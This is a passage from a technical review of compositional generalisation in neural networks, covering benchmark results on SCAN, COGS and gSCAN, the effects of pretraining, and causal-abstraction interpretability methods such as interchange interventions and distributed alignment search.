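The original length split has a cutoff of 22, and even the best networks got only 20% of it right. At that cutoff, some combinations of words are missing from the training data, and they make up 80% of the test. A slightly higher cutoff brings them back into training, and networks with relative position embeddings can then handle much longer outputs. The low scores on the original split therefore came from both the missing combinations and the longer outputs, and relative position embeddings solved only the length problem.

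Some of these gains arguably depended on looking at the test set. Csordás and colleagues explain that they analysed results on the generalisation set because ordinary held-out examples could not guide them, and they report the best scaling scheme for each dataset. Keysers and colleagues had warned that this sort of tuning leaks information. The objection applies less to the rise to 65% on COGS, which required only longer training. Csordás and colleagues call for benchmarks with a separate set of new combinations for use during development. They also recommend selecting models by accuracy, because on CFQ and COGS the loss on new combinations rose during training even as accuracy improved.

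Changes to the architecture can matter as much as changes to training. In gSCAN, which Laura Ruis and colleagues introduced in 2020, a network receives a command such as "walk to a red circle hesitantly" and a grid of objects, and outputs the actions that carry out the command. In *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021) used a general-purpose Transformer with attention in both directions between the words and the grid. The table gives the share of action sequences that were entirely correct, averaged over five runs.

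| What is new in the test | Earlier baseline | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Commands that name yellow squares by colour and shape | 55% | 99.9% |
| Red squares as the target | 24% | 99.3% |
| Circles of size 2 described as "small" | 35% | 99.0% |
| Squares of size 3 that need two pushes | 93% | 100.0% |
| Targets to the south-west | 0% | 0% |
| "Cautiously", after one training example | 0% | 0% |
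| "Pull" combined with "while spinning" | 23% | 22% |

Without the attention between words and grid, accuracy on the yellow and red squares fell to about 32%. The whole-sequence scores in the last two rows leave out that the network moved to the correct object in 98% of the "cautiously" commands and 88% of the "pull" commands. It had solved the visual part of the task but got the manner of moving wrong. It failed to combine a verb with an adverb, a kind of failure already known from SCAN.

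Qiu and colleagues then built a harder test with commands about objects such as "a blue square north of a red circle". When the target lay south-west of the other object, a relation that never occurred in training, the Transformer scored 50%. A version without attention between words and grid scored 87%, although it was slightly worse on familiar relations. That attention had solved most of gSCAN but lowered accuracy on the new relation, and no version did best on every split.

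### When the training data do not settle the answer

Some low scores reflect the design of the test more than the network's ability. COGS measures understanding through logical forms, and Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) argue in *ReCOGS* that details of those forms that don't affect meaning do affect the results. For instance, COGS numbers its variables by word position, so a sentence with twelve nested clauses needs higher numbers than any in the training data. A network could analyse the sentence correctly and still fail to write those numbers.

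The training data may also be insufficient for the generalisation that a test demands. In *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, Geiger, Cases and colleagues call a test fair only if the data are sufficient. Sixteen functions fit the twelve examples of hierarchical equality equally well, so those examples fail this condition unless something else favours the intended rule.

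In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) show that the same ambiguity can arise when every part occurs in training. In their main experiments, each task combines a few modules, each of which is a table of weights. They multiply each chosen module by a strength between 0.5 and 1, add the results, and use the sum as the hidden layer of a small network. A separate network has to learn to give the right output for any input and any combination of modules.

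A tiny case shows where the ambiguity comes from. Suppose that a module is a pair of weights and that a task with total weights (a, b) turns a number x into

y = max(0, a·x) + max(0, b·x)

Let module P be (1, −1). Module Q could be (1, −1) as well, or it could be (−1, 1). With x = 1 and both strengths equal to 1, the outputs are:

| Task | If Q = (1, −1) | If Q = (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| P alone | 1 | 1 |
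| Q alone | 1 | 1 |
| P and Q together | 2 | 0 |

The two versions of Q also agree for every other value of x when Q occurs alone. Therefore, no number of training examples of P and Q separately can show what they do together. A third module that occurs with each of them can supply the missing information. If R = (1, 0), then Q and R together give 2 under the first version and 1 under the second. Redhardt and colleagues therefore require connected training data, in which no group of modules always occurs apart from the rest. In their experiments, networks generalised worse when the data were not connected, when a module was missing, or when a few modules were rare.

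With good coverage, ordinary fully connected networks did very well on held-out tasks. Redhardt and colleagues measured success by R², the share of the variation in the correct outputs that the network's outputs account for. With 16 modules and up to three per task, R² was between 0.95 and 1.00 for all six ways of specifying which modules to combine, including a verbal instruction and a set of examples. Larger networks did better given enough data, even though they had more capacity to memorise. The number of training tasks needed for an R² above 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks.

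Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a network can approximate the whole family of tasks using a number of neurons that grows only linearly with the number of modules, whereas memorising every combination requires exponentially many. They do not establish when training is guaranteed to find the smaller solution. Their results come from synthetic tasks, where the researcher knows the modules and controls which occur together. Researchers cannot check coverage this way for ordinary text or photographs.

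In image tasks, coverage also appears to matter more than the amount of data. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, separately varied the number of examples, the diversity of concepts and the share of combinations, and found that diversity drove generalisation. The widely used pretrained vision models DINO and CLIP scored above chance on their tests, but not perfectly. In language tasks, more examples can still help. *-CFQ* reports continued gains from larger training sets, although new combinations remained difficult at every size.

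*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) describes a robot learner that practised a third of the possible commands and then attempted the rest. It succeeded on 85.1% of the unpractised commands with a vocabulary of 6 verbs, 6 adjectives and 5 nouns, but on 29% with 4 verbs, 4 adjectives and 3 nouns, although its performance on practised commands stayed high. The larger vocabulary allows 180 commands and the smaller one 48, so the robot had fewer examples as well as fewer words, and the comparison does not show how much each contributed to the drop. Qiu and colleagues similarly found on gSCAN that their Transformer needed about 40% of the original 360,000 training examples before its scores levelled off on most splits, but more than 80% of a smaller set with fewer words.

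Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) report in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* that standard networks score near-perfectly on SCAN's new-verb test after simple changes to the training distribution. They conclude that earlier work underestimated these networks. The result does not show that the networks can succeed with the original training data. A critic in the tradition of Fodor and Pylyshyn would ask for that, because a person who learns a new verb can use it with "twice" without first needing a specially prepared vocabulary.

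### What pretraining adds

Most current language models are pretrained on a very large body of text before they are evaluated on a benchmark, and this pretraining makes a large difference to the scores. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, trained several Transformers on SCAN and COGS until they converged, starting from either random or pretrained weights. The SCAN figures are averages over seven splits.

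| Network | Weights | SCAN, random start | SCAN, pretrained | COGS, random start | COGS, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marian, German-to-French translation | 74 million | 59% | 71% | 63% | 83% |
| T5-base, mostly English text | 220 million | 43% | 65% | 32% | 83% |
| T5-3B, mostly English text | 3 billion | 3% | 76% | 16% | 84% |

Without pretraining, the larger networks did worse. Orhan suggests they overfit these small datasets. With pretraining, the larger networks no longer did worse, and the largest did best on SCAN.

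The gains on COGS stop just below 86%, the score a model would get by solving every lexical case and no structural ones. T5-base got 96% of the lexical cases right in a later replication, so its overall score of 83% implies that it solved only about 5% of the structural ones and that pretraining had helped very little with new sentence structures.

The lexical gains may be misleading, because T5 learned from a huge collection of web pages. COGS treats "hedgehog" as an object as a new use, but the web pages almost certainly contain it. Najoung Kim, Tal Linzen and Paul Smolensky tested the effect of this exposure in 2022 by replacing the controlled words. In one version they used strings such as "bahufowu", after checking that these did not occur in the web collection. In the other they added new symbols to T5's vocabulary, each with its own vector. They also tested the replacements in new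 sentences, in the same role as in training.

| Form of the controlled words | Familiar role | New role | Whole generalisation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 97% | 96% | 83% |
| Invented strings | 70–78% | 74–80% | 64–69% |
| New vectors, random at the start | 79% | 37% | 32% |
| New vectors, close to the average of existing ones | 38% | 7% | 6% |

Kim, Linzen and Smolensky conclude that earlier work had overestimated what pretrained models can do. The clearest support comes from the randomly initialised new vectors, where accuracy fell from 79% in familiar roles to 37% in new ones. With invented strings, accuracy was about the same in both roles, so the drop from 96% seems to come mainly from the difficulty of handling an odd word, and much less from a failure to move it into a new role.

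Poor vectors can make sound processing look faulty. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) examines a Transformer that failed on new nouns because their vectors had received no training. The nouns produced almost identical activations, with an average cosine of about 0.999, and the problem disappeared when the researchers substituted the vectors of trained nouns. Poor vectors cannot fully explain T5's result with new vectors, because T5 reproduced every training sentence with the new symbols and used them correctly in most familiar roles. A smaller T5 scored 75% with new vectors when it had no pretraining and 28% after full pretraining, so pretraining lowered the score in this setting.

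Orhan's other results suggest that exposure to the test words does not explain the whole benefit. The German-to-French model had no English training data and still reached 83% on COGS. CodeT5, a model trained mostly on computer programs, did about as well. A model of the same design trained on protein sequences scored only 16%, half the score it reached when starting from random initial weights. Pretraining evidently supplies something more general than familiarity with the test words, though the training material has to resemble language in some respect.

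Replacing words does not control which sentence structures a model has seen. *Evaluating Structural Generalization in Neural Machine Translation* (2024) found that Llama 2, a pretrained language model, translated new structures better than a Transformer trained from scratch, though a gap remained between its ordinary and generalisation scores. The paper does not attribute Llama 2's advantage to greater compositional ability, because it is hard to establish which structures were absent from its pretraining data.

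The effect of making pretrained models larger depends on how researchers use them. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) reports a 2022 comparison in which larger models did no better, or did worse, when researchers fine-tuned them (trained them further on the task). Models that only received examples in the prompt improved with size, but smaller fine-tuned models still beat them. On a related problem, however, *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) found that larger models were much less prone to judge two sentences by how many words they share.

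The early gap between ordinary and compositional scores has narrowed on many datasets, according to the review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024). New structures are the main exception. SLOG (Bingzhi Li and colleagues, 2023), a successor to COGS, adds many more structural cases, and the best Transformers in its first evaluation got about 41% right. *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, by Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts, compares an easy COGS task with a hard one on which it reports that no current model makes progress. They attribute the contrast to deep properties of the tasks, so failure on the hard task does not necessarily count against the models.

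### Practice in recombining and help from the prompt

Researchers have also raised scores by teaching recombination directly. In meta-learning, a network trains on many related tasks instead of one, so that it learns how to learn a new task of the same kind. In 2023, Lake and Baroni applied this idea by training a Transformer on a long series of small languages, each of which assigned its own meanings to invented words. For each language, the network saw a few instructions with their correct outputs and had to work out the outputs for new instructions.

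On a test of this kind, the network performed about as well as people and made some of the same mistakes. With similar training, it made very few errors on the lexical tests in SCAN and COGS, but it still failed on SCAN's length split and on the new structures in COGS. The experiment counters the claim that a standard network cannot behave systematically. It does not show that ordinary training makes networks systematic, because Lake and Baroni built practice at recombining words into every task, and the benefit did not extend to kinds of generalisation the network had not practised.

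A prompt can supply similar help without further training. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues tested least-to-most prompting on SCAN. Worked examples in the prompt led a language model to break a long command into shorter ones, translate the shortest first, and use each answer in the next step. With 14 examples, an OpenAI model trained on code translated at least 99% of the commands correctly on every split, including the length split. Its accuracy was 16% when the examples showed step-by-step reasoning but did not break the command into shorter ones.

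The model clearly had the knowledge to translate the pieces and join them, which the 16% score alone would not have shown. The 99% score overstates what it does unaided, because the examples in the prompt showed it how to divide the problem, which is part of the compositional procedure. A score obtained this way measures the model and its prompt together.

### Benchmarks that disagree

If these benchmarks measured one general ability, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, tested this by evaluating six kinds of model on 18 splits of four datasets. Two of the models were pretrained (T5 and BART), three started from random weights (a Transformer and two LSTMs), and one, Neural-BTG, had an architecture designed for compositional tasks. SCAN and COGS consist of sentences generated from rules, while people wrote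 the questions in GeoQuery and Spider.

Agreement between each pair of splits was measured with Kendall's τ, a correlation between two rankings. Six models form 15 pairs. If there are no ties, τ is the number of model pairs ranked in the same order on both splits, minus the number ranked in opposite orders, divided by 15. It equals 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. If 9 pairs are in the same order and 6 are in opposite orders, then τ = (9 − 6)/15 = 0.2.

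The average agreement over all 153 pairs of splits was 0.22, close to the value in that example. Only 10 pairs exceeded 0.7, the researchers' threshold for high agreement. Random variation accounts for some but not most of the disagreement, since repeated training runs on the same split agreed at 0.76 on average. For example, BART scored 79% on the COGS generalisation set but 0.4% on SCAN's "jump" split. T5 scored 95% on the "jump" split but 14% on SCAN's length split, slightly less than a simple LSTM.

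In Sun and colleagues' comparisons, the choice of sentences influenced the ranking of models at least as much as the kind of generalisation under test. Splits might disagree because they test different abilities, as Hupkes and colleagues' five-way division would suggest, so Sun and colleagues compared splits that define compositional generalisation in the same way. Average agreement was 0.32 when two splits used the same method on different datasets and 0.38 when they used different methods on the same dataset. In a separate comparison of length splits across the four datasets, the average was only 0.16, and agreement between GeoQuery and SCAN was slightly negative (−0.09).

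Splits of the two human-written datasets ranked models more similarly, with an agreement of 0.54, than splits of the generated datasets, at 0.22. Many of the highest agreements were between an ordinary split and a compositional one, which suggests that some scores largely reflect how well a model performs on a dataset in general. Sun and colleagues also replaced words with invented strings in GeoQuery and in SCAN's "turn left" split. The pretrained models became much less accurate but the others did not, so the ranking changed again.

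With only six models, each value of τ is imprecise, and a different selection of models might give a different average. Even so, the results make it hard to treat a high score on one benchmark as evidence of a general ability to recombine parts. Such a score supports only a claim about one kind of combination in one kind of data.

### Right answers by different steps

If a network translates every SCAN command correctly, we can rule out any mechanism that would get one wrong, but several others remain. To translate "jump around right", the network could apply the meaning of "around" by producing a right turn and a jump four times over. It could also retrieve the translation of "walk around right" and replace each WALK with JUMP.

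Furrer and colleagues suggested that pretraining helps mainly by making it easier to substitute similar words and phrases for each other, which would fit T5-base's rise from 0% to 94% on the "jump" split. Orhan sees the German-to-French model's success as evidence against this explanation. More benchmark scores might not settle the question, because a network that substitutes verbs without error gives the same answers as one that expands "around" from its meaning. The two networks compute different intermediate results, so telling them apart requires finding those results in the network's activations and changing them.

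## How a network is aligned with an algorithm

To look for an algorithm's intermediate results inside a network, a researcher has to define what it means to change one of them and what effect the change should have. The theory of causal abstraction treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models, so the researcher can make the same change in each and compare the effects.

### Causal models and interventions

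A causal model consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and, for each variable, a function called a mechanism that computes its value from other variables. The circuit for hierarchical equality has seven variables: the items A1 to A4, the relations B1 and B2, and the answer C. A network is also a causal model. Its variables are its inputs, activations and outputs, and its weights and non-linear operations make up its mechanisms.

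An intervention replaces one or more mechanisms. The simplest kind holds a variable at a fixed value regardless of what would normally determine it. On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the circuit computes B1 = 0 and B2 = 1, so C = 0. If we hold B2 at 0, it no longer depends on A3 and A4. B1 and B2 are then both 0, so C becomes 1.

An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if interventions on the two have matching effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard state this condition with two translations. One, τ, turns a complete state of the network into a state of the algorithm. The other, ω, turns an intervention i on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. For every i that ω translates,

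τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i)

When a network is aligned with an algorithm, intervening on the network, running it and translating the outcome gives the same result as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm with it. This condition is stronger than requiring the network and the algorithm to give the same answer to every input, because it also covers interventions on intermediate steps.

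A researcher usually builds τ from an alignment, which assigns a separate group of activations to each variable of the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) shows that any such alignment amounts to three operations: dropping the activations assigned to no variable, merging each group into one variable, and merging the values that count as the same.

The researcher finds which activations stand for which value of a variable by running the network and the algorithm on the same input, then matching the activations that occur with the value the variable takes. The alignment fails if two inputs produce the same activations in the group aligned with a variable but different values of that variable.

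### One interchange by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard's hand-written network for binary items is small enough to check this on paper. Its first layer has four activations:

h1 = max(0, A1 − A2)
h2 = max(0, A2 − A1)
h3 = max(0, A3 − A4)
h4 = max(0, A4 − A3)

The sum h1 + h2 is the size of the difference within the first pair, and h3 + h4 is the size of the difference within the second. The second layer compares these sizes and also passes them on:

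g1 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)
g2 = max(0, h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)
g3 = h1 + h2
g4 = h3 + h4

The output is

y = max(0, g1 + g2 − 0.99·g3 − 0.99·g4)

and the network's answer is yes (C = 1) if y is 0, and no otherwise. The minus signs matter. With weights of +0.99, y would be 1.98 when both pairs differ, as in (1, 0, 1, 0), and the answer would wrongly be no.

The alignment assigns h1 and h2 to B1, and h3 and h4 to B2. Each variable is 1 when both of its activations are 0. The alignment does not assign the second layer to any variable.

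An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, tests the alignment. It needs a base input, on which the network runs, and a source input, which supplies the new values. Here the base is (1, 0, 1, 1), the source is (0, 0, 1, 0), and the activations to replace are those for B1:

| Run | h1, h2 | h3, h4 | g1, g2, g3, g4 | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
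| Source | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Base, with h1 and h2 from the source | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |

The algorithm predicts the same change. B1 is 1 in the source, because the first two items match, and B2 is 1 in the base, so C should be 1. The yes comes from combining the first relation of the source with the second relation of the base. It cannot be a copy of the answer to either input, because the network answers no to both without the intervention.

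One successful interchange is weak evidence, so researchers test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchanges after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. The sixteen binary inputs allow 256 interchanges for B1, 256 for B2, and 4,096 that replace both, each with a value from its own source input. The hand-written network gives the predicted answer in all of them. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues wrote a larger network by hand for three shapes, where the 81 possible inputs allow 531,441 double interchanges, and used a program to confirm that it matches the algorithm.

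Suppose a researcher instead assigned only h1 to B1. On the base (0, 1, 1, 1), h1 is 0 and h2 is 1. A source with a matching first pair also has h1 = 0, so the swap changes nothing and the network's answer is still no, although the algorithm's answer is yes. Counting all the cases gives an IIA of 11/16, or 69%. This is only about 19 percentage points above the score for swapping nothing, which is 50% because the base and the source have the same B1 half of the time.

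IIA tests the network's mechanism only when the source and base are different inputs. If they are always the same, swapping has no effect and IIA equals the network's ordinary accuracy.

### Finding information is not enough

Probing is an older way to study the inside of a network. A probe is a small model that learns to predict a property, such as whether two items match, from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, but the network may not use it.

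Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, demonstrate the difference with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. It has three hidden units:

u1 = x + y
u2 = x + y + z
u3 = z

The output is u2. Suppose the proposed algorithm first adds x and y and then adds z to the result. A probe can read x + y from u1 without error, which seems to confirm the first step, but an interchange does not support it. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), the algorithm predicts 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The interchange changes u1 from 3 to 9, but the output stays at 6 because it does not depend on u1.

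Probes can also succeed by memorising. Geiger, Lu and colleagues trained probes on BERT, a pretrained language model, after fine-tuning it to judge how the meanings of two sentences are related. The probes predicted the relation between corresponding words almost perfectly at nearly every position in the sentences. But in the lower layers they also did well on a control task that gave each pair of words an arbitrary label. The lower layers contain a lot of information about which words are present, so a probe may memorise the label for each pair.

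Attribution methods measure causal effects, but they give each part of the network a single score for its contribution to the output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues consider a network that adds four numbers by computing two partial sums. On the input (3, 4, 5, 2), the partial sums are 3 + 4 and 5 + 2. Both equal 7, so a standard attribution method gives both units a score of 7. Interchange interventions would distinguish the units, because replacing the first unit's value with its value on a source input brings in the sum of the source's first two numbers, while doing the same to the second unit brings in the sum of the last two.

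### Variables spread across neurons

In a trained network, one neuron can contribute to several variables, and one variable can be spread over many neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a network for logical "and", which should answer yes only if both inputs, p and q, are 1:

h1 = 0.94·p − 0.34·q
h2 = 0.34·p + 0.94·q

The network outputs yes if h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the hidden layer is the input rotated by 20°.

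The proposed algorithm stores p in one variable and q in another, then combines them. Suppose that h1 represents p and h2 represents q. For the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), we replace the base's value of h1 with the source's. The algorithm now has p = 1 from the source and q = 1 from the base, so it predicts yes. In the network, h1 becomes 0.60 while h2 stays at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, and the network's answer is no.

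Rotating the activations back by 20° gives two new coordinates:

r1 = 0.94·h1 + 0.34·h2
r2 = −0.34·h1 + 0.94·h2

Apart from rounding, r1 equals p and r2 equals q. The base is again (0, 1), and taking r1 from the source changes it to (1, 1). Rotating this back to the original axes gives h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28. These add up to 1.88, and the network answers yes, as predicted. The same reasoning applies to every other pair of inputs, so the rotated alignment has an IIA of 100%.

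The neuron-by-neuron alignment also has a fairly high IIA. For each of the two variables, only one of the sixteen base-source pairs gives the wrong answer, so the IIA is 15/16, or 94%. This is partly because the algorithm predicts no in twelve of the sixteen cases, so a network that always answered no would reach 75%. An alignment that uses the wrong axes can therefore have a high IIA when one answer is much more common than the other.

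The function that re-expresses the activations is called the alignment map. It must be invertible so that the researcher can change one coordinate and then recover a complete set of activations from which the network can continue running. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that a network implements an algorithm if some permitted map turns the network into a model that the algorithm abstracts. Whether a network implements an algorithm therefore depends on which maps the researcher permits.

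Most work permits only rotations or other linear maps when aligning a network with an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small recurrent networks that repeat sequences as an exception. These networks store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in the vector's magnitude, so no linear map separates the two.

### Learning the rotation

In the "and" network, the weights show which rotation to use. For a trained network, Geiger, Wu and colleagues learn one with distributed alignment search (DAS):

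1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and the number of dimensions k that each variable will occupy after the rotation. The network's own weights stay fixed from here on.
2. Sample a base input and a source input for each variable to be swapped. Work out what the algorithm would answer on the base with those variables taken from the sources.
3. Run the network on all of these inputs and rotate the activations of the chosen layer. Copy each variable's k dimensions from its source into the base, rotate back, and let the network finish its computation.
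4. Compare the network's answer with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to bring them closer. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with many samples.
5. Keep the rotation fixed and measure IIA on pairs of inputs that played no part in learning it.

For two variables such as B1 and B2, step 3 has the formula

h′ = R⁻¹ ( P0·R·h(b) + P1·R·h(s1) + P2·R·h(s2) )

Here h(b) is the layer's activations on the base, h(s1) and h(s2) are its activations on the two sources, and R is the rotation. P1 keeps the dimensions that belong to the first variable and sets the others to zero, P2 does the same for the second variable, and P0 keeps the dimensions that belong to neither. Using the base itself as s2 leaves B2 unchanged.

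Step 4 minimises the cross-entropy between the network's output and the algorithm's prediction. If the algorithm predicts the answer c, the loss is

loss(R) = − Σ log p(c)

where p(c) is the probability that the network gives to c after the intervention, and the sum runs over the sampled combinations of base and sources. A sample adds 0.11 to the loss if that probability is 0.9, and 2.30 if it is 0.1. IIA itself is less suitable for gradient descent because it only counts right and wrong answers, so a tiny rotation usually leaves it unchanged.

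The training labels in DAS are the algorithm's predictions under intervention. They specify which answer should follow from a swap, but not what the activations should look like. A probe, in contrast, is trained on the value of the variable itself.

### The result on hierarchical equality

Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied DAS to their three-layer network for hierarchical equality. They learned each rotation from 640,000 examples, which took less than ten minutes on one graphics processor. They compared DAS with two neuron-by-neuron alignments. For the first, they searched groups of adjacent neurons and kept those with the highest IIA. For the second, they replaced the learned rotation with a similar map that only reorders neurons or flips their signs.

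The table gives the first-layer IIA for the three candidate algorithms. Each column heading names what that algorithm stores before the final step.

| Method | Both relations | First relation only | First item |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, 16 neurons, 1 dimension per variable | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| DAS, 16 neurons, 2 dimensions per variable | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| DAS, 16 neurons, 8 dimensions per variable | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
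| DAS, 32 neurons, 16 dimensions per variable | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Search over groups of neurons | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Neuron alignment closest to the rotation | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

With a rotation, the algorithm that stores both relations fits perfectly or almost perfectly, while the neuron-by-neuron alignments reach an IIA of at most 0.73, where chance is about 0.5. A network that computes both relations also fits the algorithm that stores only the first, so that algorithm is not really a competing explanation. The algorithm that stores the first item is a competing explanation, but it does not fit the network.

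The IIA for both relations falls to between 0.51 and 0.67 in the second layer and is about 0.5 in the third. The network has probably begun to combine the two relations by then, so they are no longer represented in separate places.

The search over neurons tried only 32 of the about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32. It took 31 seconds, and testing every group at that speed would take about 18 years. The search missed at least one better alignment, since the neuron alignment derived from the rotation scored 0.73 and the best one the search found scored 0.60. The comparison therefore shows that DAS finds a much better alignment in practice, but it does not show how high an alignment with separate neurons could score.

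IIA can also be 1.00 for B1 and B2 even if the network has not yet compared the items. If the first two items of the base are replaced with those of the source before any computation, the right answer is always the one that the algorithm predicts for swapping B1. Any network that solves the task would therefore score 100% with B1 aligned to the raw items. Likewise, a subspace in the first layer might contain only copies of the two items, which the network compares later.

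Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested whether the subspace for the first relation merely stores the items. They kept the first rotation fixed and learned a second one inside that subspace to look for a part that stores the first item's identity. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for that part was at most 0.51. They conclude that the network represents the relation itself and doesn't merely store the items.

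The same test gave a different result for a BERT model. The model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. The algorithm has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first word entails the second. In the model's ninth layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 with 256 of the 768 dimensions for each variable. But the subspace for entailment could be split almost perfectly (0.97 to 0.98) into parts that store the identities of the words. The subspace therefore represented the two words, from which the model could compute the entailment relation later, and not the relation itself.

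### Letting the subspace find its own size

DAS requires the researcher to choose the number of dimensions. To be sure of finding the right number for a layer with 1,024 dimensions, a researcher would have to run DAS with every number from 1 to 1,024. Researchers usually try only a few and may miss the right one. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the number of dimensions together with the rotation.

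After the rotation, the dimensions have an order, and each variable occupies a stretch of them between two boundaries. Boundless DAS treats the boundaries as adjustable numbers. A whole number of dimensions cannot change gradually, so the method starts with soft edges. For a stretch between the boundaries b1 and b2, dimension k takes this share of its value from the source:

m(k) = σ((k − b1)/β) · σ((b2 − k)/β)

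The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The rest of the value, 1 − m(k), comes from the base. The temperature β controls how soft the edges are. If the boundaries are 0 and 10 and β = 2, dimension 9 takes 62% of its value from the source and dimension 12 still takes 27%. With β = 0.1, the shares are practically 100% and 0%.

Wu and colleagues gradually lower β during training, so that the loss can shift the boundaries early on and the edges become sharp towards the end. For evaluation, they round every share to 0 or 1, so the intervention is an ordinary swap again. The loss is otherwise the same as in DAS. These changes made the method practical for Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model, which they aligned with simple algorithms for checking whether a price lies in a given range.

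Their work also shows why IIA needs a baseline for each algorithm. Two of their candidate algorithms scored about 0.50 with a random rotation in place of the learned one, and the other two scored about 0.60. The baselines differ because the algorithms differ in how often a swap should change the answer. IIA also rarely exceeds the network's ordinary accuracy by much, because a model that often answers wrongly without an intervention will usually answer wrongly after one too.

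### The alignment map can overfit

DAS learns its rotation by training, so the rotation, like any trained model, can fit its training examples for the wrong reasons. This is easier for larger rotations because they have more independent parameters. A 16-dimensional rotation has 120 and a 32-dimensional one has 496, both very few compared with 640,000 training examples. In Alpaca, each position in the text has 4,096 activations per layer, so the rotation matrix has 16.8 million entries, about half of which can vary independently.

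Measuring IIA on held-out pairs guards against memorising particular examples. Geiger, Wu and colleagues constructed 19,200 test pairs for hierarchical equality, but they describe their reported scores as IIA on the training data, and they report the best of three runs. Memorisation is unlikely to explain a score of 1.00 with so few parameters. It would be a serious concern in a larger model, and choosing the run, layer and subspace size with the highest IIA adds to that concern.

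Held-out pairs are less useful against another kind of overfitting, in which the rotation exploits directions that happen to steer the output correctly. Geiger, Wu and colleagues looked for this by applying DAS to networks with random weights, which perform at chance on hierarchical equality. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks, but the IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input (16 numbers across the four items), although these networks had never learned the task.

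Geiger, Wu and colleagues regard the experiment as a check that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. That interpretation fits the small networks better than the large ones. In the large networks, a wide enough layer had so many random directions that some could serve as B1 and B2. Such directions can work equally well on new pairs of the same kind, so a held-out test may not reveal them. This happened even though the map was only a rotation. If the map can be any invertible function, it can fit almost any algorithm to almost any network under fairly weak assumptions.

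## Alignments that fit without describing the model

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that causal abstraction becomes trivial if the alignment map can be any invertible function. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task then fits every network that solves the task, with an IIA of 100%. The proof does not carry over to linear maps, but linear maps, and even rotations, can still mislead by producing the predicted answers through activations that have nothing to do with how the network normally reaches its answers.

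### When the map does the work

The theorem assumes that:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that make the rest of the network give that answer outright, without a tie.
4. The network is large enough to assign one neuron to each variable of the algorithm, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
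5. The network solves the task.

Hierarchical equality with sixteen binary inputs is a small example of how the proof works. We can number the inputs from 0 to 15 by reading A1 to A4 as a binary number, so that (1, 0, 1, 1) is input 11 and (0, 0, 1, 0) is input 2. If a layer has three neurons and its activations differ for all sixteen inputs, we can choose a map that re-expresses the activations for input 11 as (11, 11, 11), those for input 2 as (2, 2, 2), and likewise for the other inputs. The first coordinate is assigned to B1, the second to B2, and the third to neither. Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so it determines the values of both B1 and B2.

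If we swap B1 with input 11 as the base and input 2 as the source, the result is (2, 11, 11), which no input produces. The map has to turn this triple back into activations before the network can continue, and we can choose which ones. The algorithm predicts yes, as it did for the same swap in the hand-written network, so we pick activations that make the rest of the network output yes. Of the 16^3 = 4,096 triples, 4,080 mix different inputs, and we can handle each of these the same way. The map stays invertible because activations can be any real numbers, so there are enough unused ones to give each triple its own. The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

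Whoever fills in this table works out B1 and B2. The network only has to represent each input differently and be able to answer both yes and no. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting. They stress that the theorem proves only that such a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

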